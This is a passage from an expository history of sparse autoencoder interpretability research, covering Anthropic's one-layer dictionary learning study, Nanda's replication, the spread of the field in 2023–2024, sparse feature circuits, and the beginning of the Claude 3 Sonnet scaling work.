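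### A model small enough to check

The transformer had one attention layer, one MLP layer of 512 neurons, and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They used this much data for such a small model because they hoped that long training would give it cleaner features.

They had practical reasons for choosing a model this weak. It probably has fewer features than a large one, so a small dictionary might cover most of them, and small dictionaries are cheap enough to train many times with different settings. A single layer also makes the effect of a latent easy to calculate. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Here, only fixed weights and a normalisation step come between the MLP layer and the logits. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i(x)$,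 it changes the logit of token $k$ by roughly

$$\Delta_k \approx f_i(x)\, v_{ik}$$

where $v_{ik}$ comes from multiplying the latent's direction by the weights that follow it. In a deeper model, later layers would also process the latent's output, and no such simple formula would hold.

The logits depend almost linearly on this layer, which is convenient but also limits what the experiment can show. It gives a special reason to expect the layer's features to be directions, and that reason may not apply to features in the middle of a deep model. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this and cited the Pythia results as evidence that SAEs also work in deeper models.

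Anthropic's researchers tried several classical dictionary learning methods before settling on SAEs, but had problems with overfitting. They also wanted a method that would scale and would not be much better than the model at separating features. Recovering sparse features exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general, so the model can't be doing it either.

Most of the analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons. The team trained it on billions of activations because more data seemed to make the latents sharper. At four points in training, they found the dead latents, those that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps, and reset them to respond to inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly, so that they might become useful.

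### The Arabic latent

One latent seemed to respond to Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. Bricken and colleagues picked it for close study because a computer can recognise Arabic script from its character codes, so they could check their reading of the latent on 40 million tokens instead of a few dozen passages.

Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The weak activations are harder to explain, but they have less effect on the model's predictions.

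The latent also misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a second Arabic latent fired on those five. The tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the latent fires only on the last one, while another latent fires on the first. Overall, its activation had a 0.74 correlation with the automatic test for Arabic script.

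So far, this shows only that the latent tracks something in the text. The model might not use it. To find out, the team ran the model as far as the MLP layer, subtracted the latent's contribution and let the model finish:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Predictions of Arabic tokens became worse, but in one passage the prediction of a full stop, which many scripts share, improved. The team also tried the opposite, holding the latent at its highest observed value while giving the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas. The model produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

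These tests are strong evidence because the SAE trains only on activations, with no information about how the rest of the model uses them. If a latent only matched a pattern in the text, there would be no reason to expect its direction to raise the probability of Arabic characters.

The team then checked whether the SAE had just rediscovered a neuron. They looked at the 20 passages that activated each neuron most and found Arabic for only one neuron, in a single passage. Eighteen of that neuron's other passages were in English. The latent's direction draws on many neurons, 27 of them with weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest of these weights are negative. The neuron whose activity best matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone studying this model neuron by neuron would have missed the Arabic feature.

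Finally, the team trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, and trained an SAE on that. Its closest latent had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic latent and also responded to Arabic script. They repeated the whole analysis for three other latents:

| What the latent responds to | Correlation with the automatic test | Correlation with the closest latent in the second model |
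|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Base64 encodes computer data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. The base64 latent's low correlation in the first column may be due to its test, which also accepts hexadecimal strings (numbers written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F), and these have their own latent. The DNA latent often seemed more accurate than its test, which rejected sequences containing spaces. Both explanations are plausible, but the team proposed them after seeing the mismatch, so for base64 the causal tests are stronger evidence than the correlation.

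### How readable a typical latent is

Bricken and colleagues said they had hand-picked these four latents because they were easy to test. Another latent responds to text about fantasy games, for which nobody can write a simple automatic test. They used human ratings to judge typical latents.

Adam Jermyn, who had since joined the project as one of the paper's authors, rated latents and neurons without being told which was which. Earlier work had mostly judged units by the passages that activate them most, which can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic. The team therefore divided each unit's activation range into equal intervals and had him rate them separately. He scored 412 intervals from 162 units, giving each interval up to 14 points for his confidence in his interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the passages and the tokens that the unit made more likely.

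The median score was 12 for latent intervals and 0 for neurons, so the rater could not guess what a typical neuron represented. A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but it rests on one person's judgement, and someone who knew what polysemantic neurons look like could often have guessed which kind of unit he was rating. The team had also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, which never fired or fired on fewer than one token in a million. As with the Arabic latent, higher intervals fitted the interpretations better than lower ones, possibly because the SAE's directions are slightly off.

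To test a larger sample, the team used Claude as Cunningham and colleagues had used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but made the test harder. Claude read 49 examples, wrote a description, then used it to predict activations in 60 new examples of nine tokens each. Twenty of these contained the tokens that activate the latent most, but in other contexts. A description such as "the word 'the'" would therefore fail if the latent responds to "the" only in texts about machine learning. Claude predicted the activations of latents significantly better than those of neurons.

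In a separate test, Claude used only the description of each unit to predict which tokens on a list the unit makes more likely. The unit did this for half of the tokens, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons.

The activation scores depend heavily on the choice of examples. A typical latent is off almost everywhere, so the team had to include many passages where it is on. When they reweighted the examples to match how often the latent fires in ordinary text, many latents scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. The team objected, correctly, that this version penalises a description severely for even a few false alarms, but false alarms matter to anyone who wants to use a description to monitor a model. The scores were also no higher for the trained model than for a copy with shuffled weights,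 a problem that *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) later brought to wider attention.

The question Bricken and colleagues felt least able to answer was how much of the layer the latents explain. The largest SAE, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5% of the loss, compared with 79% for the main one. But zeros are a poor baseline, as mentioned earlier. In informal experiments, the team also trained transformers from scratch with a much smaller MLP layer, and these reached similarly high percentages, so a high score doesn't require reproducing most of what the layer does.

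Loss recovered also includes the contribution of latents that nobody can interpret. A better test would be to replace each latent's activation with the value its written description predicts, and measure how well the model still works. The team did not attempt this, but estimated that the simplest version would cost between \$12,500 and \$25,000 for 100,000 latents on a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

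### Feature splitting

The smallest SAE, with 512 latents, had one latent that seemed to fire on all base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart, since one fired mostly on letters and the other on digits. The difference matters for predicting the next token because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is never followed by another. The digit latent therefore promotes much the same tokens as the letter latent, except for digits.

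The team could not explain the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. When they decoded the passages that most activated each of the three latents, they found readable text only in the third latent's passages. The tiny model had learned a distinction nobody had thought to look for, between base64 that encodes text and base64 that encodes other data.

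Latents for ordinary words also split. The smallest SAE had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which promoted words such as "denominator" and "remainder". In a larger SAE, one of the latents that replaced it fired on "the" in texts about machine learning and promoted "dataset" and "classifier". Another fired on "the" in abstract algebra and promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". Latents sometimes merge as well as divide, so the splits do not form a neat tree. One of the larger SAEs had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

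Bricken and colleagues suggested that a model has a very large set of true features, which come in clusters with similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. A small SAE has to cover each cluster with one broad latent, but a larger one can separate the features within it. This was a change from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which features push one another apart and end up evenly spaced. Researchers at Conjecture had taken agreement between SAEs of different sizes as a sign of success, so they worried when the SAEs learned different directions. If small SAEs give a coarse summary and large ones a detailed view, SAEs are easier to use because nobody has to find the correct number of latents first. In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic compared dictionary size to a knob that sets the resolution.

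The trouble with this account is that it can accommodate almost any disagreement between two SAEs. It also leaves open whether the model itself has a feature for "the" in physics or whether the SAE has merged two simpler ones. The L1 penalty encourages merging. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each pays a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. An SAE with one latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with strength $\sqrt{2}$:

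$$d_{\text{the}} + d_{\text{physics}} = \sqrt{2}\, \cdot \frac{d_{\text{the}} + d_{\text{physics}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The penalty for a combined latent is only about 1.41, so an SAE with spare latents will tend to learn the combination even if the model represents the two features separately.

Bricken and colleagues recognised that the penalty might be responsible, but thought the model probably does use some combined features. If it represented "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add their effects on the logits, promoting words that follow "the" and words that are common in physics. A combined feature can promote just the nouns that follow "the" in a physics paper, which gives sharper predictions. This gives a model good reason to learn combined features, but the experiments did not establish how many of the hundred "the" latents exist for this reason.

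### Whether the latents recur

The Arabic latents in the two transformers matched better than average. Across all latents in the main SAE, the median correlation with the closest latent in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues call features that recur across models universal, and they took the result as a sign that the latents are more than accidents of one training run.

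Two latents that fire on the same tokens might still have different effects. The two Arabic latents' effects on the logits had a correlation of only 0.23. In the most extreme case, two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the logits were negatively correlated. Both fire on the abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations and strongly promote the full stop that comes next. Their effects on all other tokens are small and look like noise. When the team counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, latents that fired together mostly had similar effects.

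The team pointed out that this is a weak form of universality, because the two transformers had the same design and training data. They had some evidence of a stronger form, because similar units had turned up in different models. Anthropic had earlier found neurons for base64 and hexadecimal in models with softmax linear units, and Logan Riggs Smith had found a latent for German in a six-layer model. Later work has examined in more detail how reproducible SAE latents are, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes between SAEs that behave alike and SAEs that have learned the same features.

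### Nanda's replication

Anthropic had invited several outside researchers to comment on its preliminary results. One was Neel Nanda, who had found the linear features in the Othello model. He repeated the main experiment on a public model with his own code, and the paper included a summary of his results. The full account is in Nanda (2023), *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*.

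His transformer also had one layer, but it had 2,048 neurons, used a different activation function, and was trained on web text and Python code. He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on one graphics card. His first few attempts had failed because the L1 penalty was too high and left almost every latent inactive.

The main result held up. Of the first eight latents Nanda looked at, excluding those that almost never fired, six seemed interpretable. One responded to words in headlines. Another fired on phrases such as "and I" and promoted "'ll", as in "and I'll". Nanda presented this as an impression, not a rigorous study, and with only eight latents, the true share of interpretable ones could be anywhere between about 35% and 97%.

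The latents he left aside made up about 60% of the dictionary. Each fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and they did not seem interpretable. If three quarters of the remaining 40% were interpretable, then only about 30% of the whole dictionary was. However, the rare latents contributed almost nothing, since removing them lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

Nanda also showed that replacing activations with zeros is a weak baseline. Replacing every activation with the average activation, which carries no information about the text, recovered 25% of the loss. Measured from that baseline, his SAE's score drops from 92% to $(92-25)/(100-25)$, or about 89%, so using zeros had inflated his result only slightly.

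Some of his other findings supported Anthropic's choices. About 92% of the latents that fired regularly had directions spread across many neurons rather than concentrated in a few. The encoder and decoder directions for the same latent had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, which suggests that Anthropic was right to give them separate weights. When features overlap, the best direction for detecting one differs from the direction that represents it, because the detector has to avoid responding to the others.

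He also noticed that the SAE might be wasting capacity. His model's 2,048 neurons write to a residual stream of 512 numbers, so three quarters of the dimensions in the activations cannot affect the output, but the SAE still has to reconstruct them. Anthropic's model had the same proportions. Nanda suggested training the SAE on the output of the MLP layer instead, which would also make it four times smaller.

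The rare latents had almost identical encoder directions, and when Nanda trained another SAE from a different random start, the same direction appeared again. He took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real about the transformer, but could not work out what it meant. A reader suggested in the comments that these latents were gradually ceasing to fire, and that the shared direction was simply the best one for firing as rarely as possible.

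Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gave a similar explanation the following February. Some neurons are weakly active on almost all text. Once the SAE has subtracted its bias, they provide a nearly constant input, which can be used to lower a latent's activation. When the L1 penalty suppresses latents that are not yet useful, training lowers all their activations through the same neurons, so they end up with the same encoder direction. The direction did depend on the transformer, as Nanda had thought, but it did not represent anything in the text. A direction can therefore recur across random seeds without being a meaningful feature. The evidence for the Arabic latent was much stronger, because it also had an identifiable trigger and a matching effect on the output.

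### Why people found it convincing

Anthropic published web pages on which anyone could browse the latents of 90 dictionaries. Each latent's entry showed passages from across its range of activation, the tokens it made more or less likely, and the effect of removing it. Readers could view the latents in random order to check whether the paper's examples were typical. Bricken and colleagues had explained that they had no satisfactory score for the dictionaries, so the pages gave readers a way to judge the latents without relying on one.

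Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who both worked on the paper, later defended this way of working in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that a number is useful only once researchers know that it tracks what they care about, and that interpretability had not reached that stage. In an example from their own team, Anthropic had replaced the L1 penalty with one that stops growing for large activations, in order to reduce shrinkage. The new SAEs were better on both L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, so the team would have adopted the new penalty if it had relied on those scores alone. But when the researchers looked at the latents, they found them much harder to interpret, and many fired far too often.

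Olah and Jermyn also argue that some observations are too intricate to be accidents, even if the observer has picked them out from many duller ones. The first drawings of cells seen through a microscope were convincing without any statistics. The latent for base64 that encodes text is somewhat convincing in the same way, because anyone can decode the passages and see the pattern. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that the structure may come from the input and not from the network. For example, a latent that fires on Arabic could just reflect how different Arabic text looks from other text. Tests of what latents do to the output therefore matter more than the passages that activate them, and the web pages showed both.

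Nanda's replication used a different model, data and code, which showed that the result did not depend on Anthropic's private tools. He released two trained SAEs, his rough training code and a tutorial that let people load an SAE and interpret a latent. Seeing a readable latent in a model they had loaded was probably more persuasive to students and independent researchers than any average score. They could also afford to run their own experiments, because a run took 12 hours on one graphics card.

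However, browsing latents is a poor way to judge how completely they explain the model. A reader who opens ten entries and understands eight learns that readable latents are common, but not how much of the model's behaviour they account for or what the SAE has missed. The format drew attention to how many latents were readable, which was the strongest part of the result.

The demonstration also did not settle whether SAEs would work on models that people use. For an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as large would need about 20 billion parameters. Many of its features would be so rare that the SAE might need much of the language model's own training data to learn them. Bricken and colleagues thought that training the SAE could cost more than training the language model. Even so, Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models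 was now "engineering rather than science". That was optimistic, since the paper listed basic scientific questions as open, including how to recognise a good feature. But it gave a laboratory with plenty of computing power an obvious next step, which was to train SAEs on larger models.

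## How the work spread, October 2023 to spring 2024

SAE research grew quickly after Anthropic's one-layer paper. No database tracks it directly, but three sources give yearly counts. LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish early results, has a *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page that lists posts on the topic with their dates, so anyone can repeat the count. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and sorts them by year. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the number of results for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a database of academic publications.

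| Year | SAE posts on LessWrong | SAE studies in the survey | Web of Science, whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | – | 3 |
| 2023 | 19 | 1 | 9 |
| 2024 | 105 | 18 | 23 |
| 2025 | 42 | 53 | – |
| 2026 | 10 (to 24 April) | 66 (to 12 October) | – |

Each column has flaws. Forum users apply the tags by hand, and a few tagged posts are off topic. Lamsiyah and colleagues searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards and dated each study by its published version, so a 2024 preprint that came out at a conference in 2025 counts towards 2025. They warn against reading their figures as a growth curve. The Web of Science search covers all of mechanistic interpretability but misses SAE papers that don't use that phrase.

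All three counts still rose steeply from 2023 to 2024. Forum posts then fell by more than half in 2025, when some researchers were concluding that the field had over-invested in SAEs. The survey's count kept rising, partly because formal publication lags behind research.

Forum posts became much more frequent in March 2024, about five months after Anthropic's paper. Twelve of the posts came before the paper, and eight more, including its announcement, appeared by the end of 2023. Another 3 followed in January 2024, 5 in February, 10 in March and 11 in April. People who read the paper in October may have needed until spring to finish a project, or they may have been waiting for the free tools that came out over the winter.

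### A list of every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* had already argued that a complete list of a model's features would help show that the model won't do certain harmful things. The strategy of listing all the features and checking whether each is safe came to be called enumerative safety. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*, traces it to *Toy Models of Superposition* and to *Interpretability Dreams*, a later Anthropic essay.

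A full list of a model's features is attractive because it would support claims about what the model will never do. Ordinary testing can't support such claims, because no set of tests covers every input and testers look only for problems they have thought of. Someone reading the full list might find a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

However, the plan requires a complete list of features, because a missing feature could be the dangerous one. That is difficult because some features are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models contain information about people who are only slightly famous, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. If an SAE were trained on 300 million tokens, such a person would appear in them fewer than 300 times. The listed features must also be the ones the model computes with, and their descriptions must hold on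 unfamiliar inputs as well as ordinary text.

Even finding a feature for deception would prove little, since a model has to represent deception to follow the plot of a novel. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested trying to show something subtler, such as that a model's deception features play no part in certain circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out one computation. To show this, researchers would need to know the model's circuits as well as its features.

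In late 2023, even the dictionaries for one-layer models were incomplete. An incomplete dictionary can reveal a dangerous feature, but it can't show that the model has none.

The only evidence of how many people this argument drew in is testimony. Samuel Marks, then a researcher at Northeastern University, later concluded from a discussion with colleagues that many people, maybe most, had been excited about SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety. Marks himself was instead excited because he thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful.

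Joseph Bloom had broader hopes. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), he called SAEs "a major scientific breakthrough" and compared them to DNA sequencing. Bloom, a former computational biologist, noted that knowing a genome doesn't cure diseases, but that researchers would never have found some treatments without this kind of knowledge. The comparison assumes that SAEs read a model as reliably as sequencers read DNA, a problem Bloom raised himself. Biologists would doubt a sequencer if the sequenced DNA didn't work when they put it back into a bacterium, and models do get worse when an SAE's output replaces their activations.

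On 3 April 2024, Lee Sharkey, the lead author of the Conjecture report, posted *Sparsify* on LessWrong, a research agenda that proposed using SAEs as the main building block for a mathematical description of a whole network. Researchers would then look for short explanations of what the parts mean. Sharkey admitted that there was no formal reason to expect sparse parts to have short explanations. The case for sparsity was that it seemed to work, together with a vague assumption that the data contain sparse features. When a reader objected that the agenda took the success of SAEs for granted, Sharkey replied that they were the best method available for such ambitious aims, and that imperfect methods can still advance a science.

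Tom Henighan made a similar argument in a research update that Anthropic published the same month. He thought that researchers might well disprove the superposition hypothesis, but that it could still lead to practical safety gains. His example was caloric theory, which wrongly explained heat as a weightless substance that flows between objects. Sadi Carnot used it to work out the cycle that still underlies the theory of heat engines. Henighan's argument is a good reason to work with SAEs, but it doesn't help enumerative safety, which depends on the list of features being right.

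### What it cost to start

Mechanistic interpretability had been a hard field to enter. *Unboxing the Black Box* links the limited interest in it to the expertise and effort needed to dissect a complex model. SAEs made the field easier to enter because training them is automatic and a beginner can start by looking through the latents.

Free materials soon followed Anthropic's paper, beginning with Nanda's SAEs and tutorial in October. According to the dates on LessWrong, Callum McDougall published browser-based exercises on 29 November, and Marks shared trained dictionaries and the code for making more on 5 December. On 21 December, Arthur Conmy listed the tricks he thought mattered most for training SAEs on one-layer models. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI cited Marks's post in their June 2024 paper.

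Bloom posted his SAEs for GPT-2 Small on 2 February 2024. OpenAI had released the 12-layer model in 2019, and interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively. He trained one SAE, with about 25,000 latents, on the residual stream at each layer. Replacing the real activations with the reconstructions raised the model's loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. On average, between 12 and 71 latents were active at a time.

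Bloom did this work in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. His mentors were Nanda and Conmy. The money came from Lightspeed Grants and from Manifund, a platform that lets chosen individuals give out grants.

He needed little money for computing. A week earlier, training one SAE had taken him 20 hours and cost about \$10. The new ones took about 3 hours each, which at the same rate comes to \$1.50 per layer, or \$18 for the whole model. They had half as many latents as the earlier SAE's 50,000 and trained on 300 million tokens instead of 1 billion. Together, these changes cut the computation by a factor of about 6.7, matching the drop in training time.

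Bloom believed that ghost gradients let him use smaller SAEs and less text. This technique, from Anthropic's January update, adds a term to the loss that pushes dead latents towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct. By the next day, a reader had pointed out an error in his code, and further tests showed that the ghost gradients had not been working as intended. The SAEs were still good, and they had few dead latents partly because they had fewer latents to begin with. Publishing the code had exposed the mistake quickly, but the episode also shows how little people understood about why a training run succeeded.

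Anthropic helped outsiders by publishing its training recipes, even though its language models were private. In its April 2024 recipe, it dropped ghost gradients and multiplied the penalty on each latent by the length of that latent's direction:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

This change closed the loophole that had required holding every direction at length 1. With this and other changes, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. The update also gave the learning rate, batch size and starting weights, so other groups did not have to find workable values by trial and error.

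People who only wanted to look at latents didn't need to train or install anything. Neuronpedia, a website that launched its platform for SAE research on 25 March 2024, let visitors browse Bloom's latents, as Anthropic's web pages had done for those of the one-layer model. For example, one latent in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small promotes the first names of presidents, and another in layer 5 responds to short passages of thanks or apology. McDougall had written an open version of the code behind Anthropic's pages, so people could also make similar displays for their own SAEs.

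With these tools, a newcomer who knew how to program could work through the exercises, load a trained SAE with a few lines of code and start an experiment. Bloom suggested beginner projects, such as finding latents that tend to be active together, or latents in neighbouring layers that track the same thing. He also suggested looking for latents whose displays are misleading, since the passages that activate a latent most strongly may not be typical of the text that activates it.

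The dates of posts on LessWrong suggest that projects of this size took weeks. A post on 16 January reported that SAEs work on the outputs of attention layers. One on 3 February extended this to GPT-2 Small, and by 6 March another had described using SAEs to inspect every attention head in that model. (An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel.) The small size of these projects also made it easy to produce negative results. A 5 March report found that SAEs had recovered only 9 of 180 board features in a model trained on Othello.

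Linear probes take even less compute than SAEs, so low compute requirements can't be the only reason people chose SAEs. A probe requires labelled data and detects only the property its maker chose in advance. A beginner who downloaded one of Bloom's SAEs had 25,000 latents to explore, most of which nobody had looked at. This probably made SAEs more appealing as a first project, although nobody surveyed newcomers about why they picked them.

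### Circuits made of latents

SAEs also revived the hope of tracing circuits in language models, as researchers had done with neurons in vision models. Adam Newgas (2025) writes in *An Introduction to SAEs and their Variants for Mech Interp* that SAEs "recapture some of that dream", because researchers can trace connections between latents instead of neurons.

The first detailed demonstration that drew wide attention came in March 2024. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, worked with Pythia-70M, one of the models that Cunningham and colleagues had used. They trained separate SAEs on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. Since an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, they kept the part it missed, which they called the error:

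$$x = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

This equation is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the SAE leaves out. The latents and errors became the nodes of a graph, and the task was to find the nodes that mattered for a given behaviour.

Suppose the behaviour is choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys". Let $m$ measure how strongly the model prefers "are". To find out how much a latent contributes, a researcher could change it from its current value $f_i$ to the value $f_i'$ that it has after "The key", and rerun the model. With tens of thousands of latents at each location, this would take far too long. A standard shortcut estimates the change from the slope of $m$:

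$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,(f_i' - f_i)$$

If a latent falls from 2 to 0 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated change in $m$ is $-0.8$. Calculating the slopes for all the latents takes only one backward pass through the model, the operation that training uses to adjust weights. The estimate can be wrong where $m$ does not change in a straight line. Marks and colleagues built the circuit from the nodes and connections whose estimated effects were above a threshold.

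One example in *Sparse Feature Circuits* was subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The keys that the man holds are". In the circuit shown on the paper's project page, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause, and a third group promotes singular or plural verb forms. Human raters found the latents in the paper's circuits significantly easier to interpret than neurons. Removing a small number of nodes could destroy the model's performance on the task, so the circuits included parts the model needs.

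The error nodes make the account of the model complete, but they are its weak point because each one is a long vector that nobody can read. Anthropic illustrated the problem with an SAE that has no latents. Every node would then be an error node, and the circuit would be very sparse but explain almost nothing. Keeping the errors visible is still useful in practice, because if an error node turns out to be important for some behaviour, the researcher knows that the SAE has missed something relevant.

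Circuits of latents are also informative only if the rest of the model responds to those latents. Jack Lindsey tested this for the same Anthropic update, using a four-layer model. He set latents to zero or doubled them, and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from other changes of similar size. The model was significantly more sensitive to the latents than expected by chance. He described the results as preliminary.

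Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to correct a classifier, with a method they called SHIFT. The classifier was trained to identify a person's profession from a short biography. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could score well by detecting gender. The group had a person decide which of the latents influencing the classifier were unrelated to profession, then switched those off. The classifier then did better on biographies in which gender did not predict profession.

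The usual remedy would be to collect examples that separate gender from profession, such as biographies of male nurses. SHIFT works without such examples, but it requires a person who can tell what the latents mean. This made it one of the first practical uses of SAEs on a problem where most other methods could not easily do as well.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* later weakened this result. It reported that SAEs were not needed for this dataset, because the relevant latents were tied to particular tokens and deleting such tokens from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still thought interpretability could, in principle, solve this kind of problem when almost nothing else could.

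In 2024, "Sparse Feature Circuits", by Marks and colleagues, gave people a reason to think that SAEs could lead to explanations of behaviour as well as lists of latents. Its abstract also describes an automatic version that produced thousands of circuits for behaviours no one had chosen in advance. Anthropic had recently used a similar gradient-based method to find circuits of latents, and Anthropic's April update recommended the paper. The paper later became an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference.

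### Mentors, laboratories and independent teams

Mechanistic interpretability was still a tiny field, with perhaps 50 full-time positions by Anthropic's estimate in April 2024. Anthropic's own team had 17 people, about a third of the field. It had hired 10 during 2023 and planned to keep growing substantially into 2025. With so few people in the field, the choices of one employer or one busy mentor could noticeably change what most of them worked on.

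Researchers also took their experience with them when they moved between groups. Like Adam Jermyn, Hoagy Cunningham moved to Anthropic. Cunningham, the first author of the Pythia paper, was writing for Anthropic's updates by April 2024, and he and McDougall both co-wrote the paper on a much larger model that Anthropic published the following month. Anthropic also shared knowledge with outside researchers through its updates. Bloom credited advice from Anthropic for much of his progress, and said he had been slow to adopt one of its suggestions about how to set the decoder's starting bias.

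In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga attributes a lot of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and the number of "excitable young people he was mentoring". However, agarriga says he did not follow the excitement at its peak in 2024. He also places Cunningham and colleagues at Conjecture, but theirs was a separate project that Sharkey supervised.

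Nanda clearly helped the work spread. He replicated Anthropic's result within three weeks and co-mentored the project that produced the GPT-2 dictionaries. But he can't have started the work, because Cunningham and colleagues submitted their paper on 15 September 2023, and he was not one of its five authors. He did not co-author *Sparse Feature Circuits* either.

The same evidence suggests that groups outside Anthropic also helped make SAEs popular. Anthropic's October paper was the most popular SAE post on LessWrong, with 289 points from readers' votes, but the post about the Pythia results has 159 and the Conjecture report has 155. *Sparse Feature Circuits* had six authors, who were independent or at Northeastern University, MIT or the Technion when it came out. These groups influenced one another, as the links between the Conjecture, Pythia and Anthropic projects show. Without Anthropic,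 there would still have been a published method, readable latents in a language model and people working to extend them. But the work would probably have spread more slowly, because much of the training advice and the design of the browsable pages came from Anthropic.

Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* page estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people were working full-time on sparse coding in 2025, at least as many as Anthropic had counted in all of mechanistic interpretability a year earlier. The estimate is rough, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic. The page lists 43 pieces of work. Nanda is an author of 12, which probably understates his influence because some of his former trainees now publish without him. But the other 31 include work from EleutherAI and from university groups in several countries.

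## Claude 3 Sonnet and public attention, May 2024

By spring 2024, researchers had found readable latents in several small language models, but nobody had published evidence that SAEs would work on a model the public used. Anthropic published such evidence on 21 May in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which describes SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model, released in March.

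In its announcement, Anthropic compared the jump in scale to going from a bottle rocket to a Saturn V and described two ways the attempt could have failed. The computation might have been too big to manage, or large models might have worked so differently from small ones that the technique produced nothing readable.

### Three dictionaries

The team studied the exact version of Sonnet that customers were using, including the fine-tuning that makes it a chatbot. They took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so SAEs for it take less compute to train. Using it also helps with what the team calls cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. The stream adds up the outputs of all the layers so far, so it combines the pieces of a feature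 from earlier layers but misses any that later layers add.

They trained SAEs of three sizes:

| Latents | Dead at the end of training | Live latents, approximately | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The last column shows feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had seen in the one-layer model. The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. A latent counted as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, so some dead latents may have responded to something very rare.

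On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance. Three hundred latents are a lot for a person to read, though they are a tiny share of 34 million. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, pointed out that the usual rule of thumb had been 20 to 100 active latents. Joseph Bloom, who had trained the GPT-2 dictionaries, replied that the true number of active features might be very high.

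### What more compute bought

AI companies plan the training of large language models with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs that predict how well bigger ones will do. Templeton and colleagues applied the same approach to SAEs. The compute $C$ needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents $F$ multiplied by the number of training steps $T$. The team trained many SAEs with different combinations of the two and recorded the lowest loss they could reach for each amount of compute. It fell approximately as a power law:

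$$L_{\min}(C) \approx k\, C^{-\alpha}, \qquad C \propto F\,T$$

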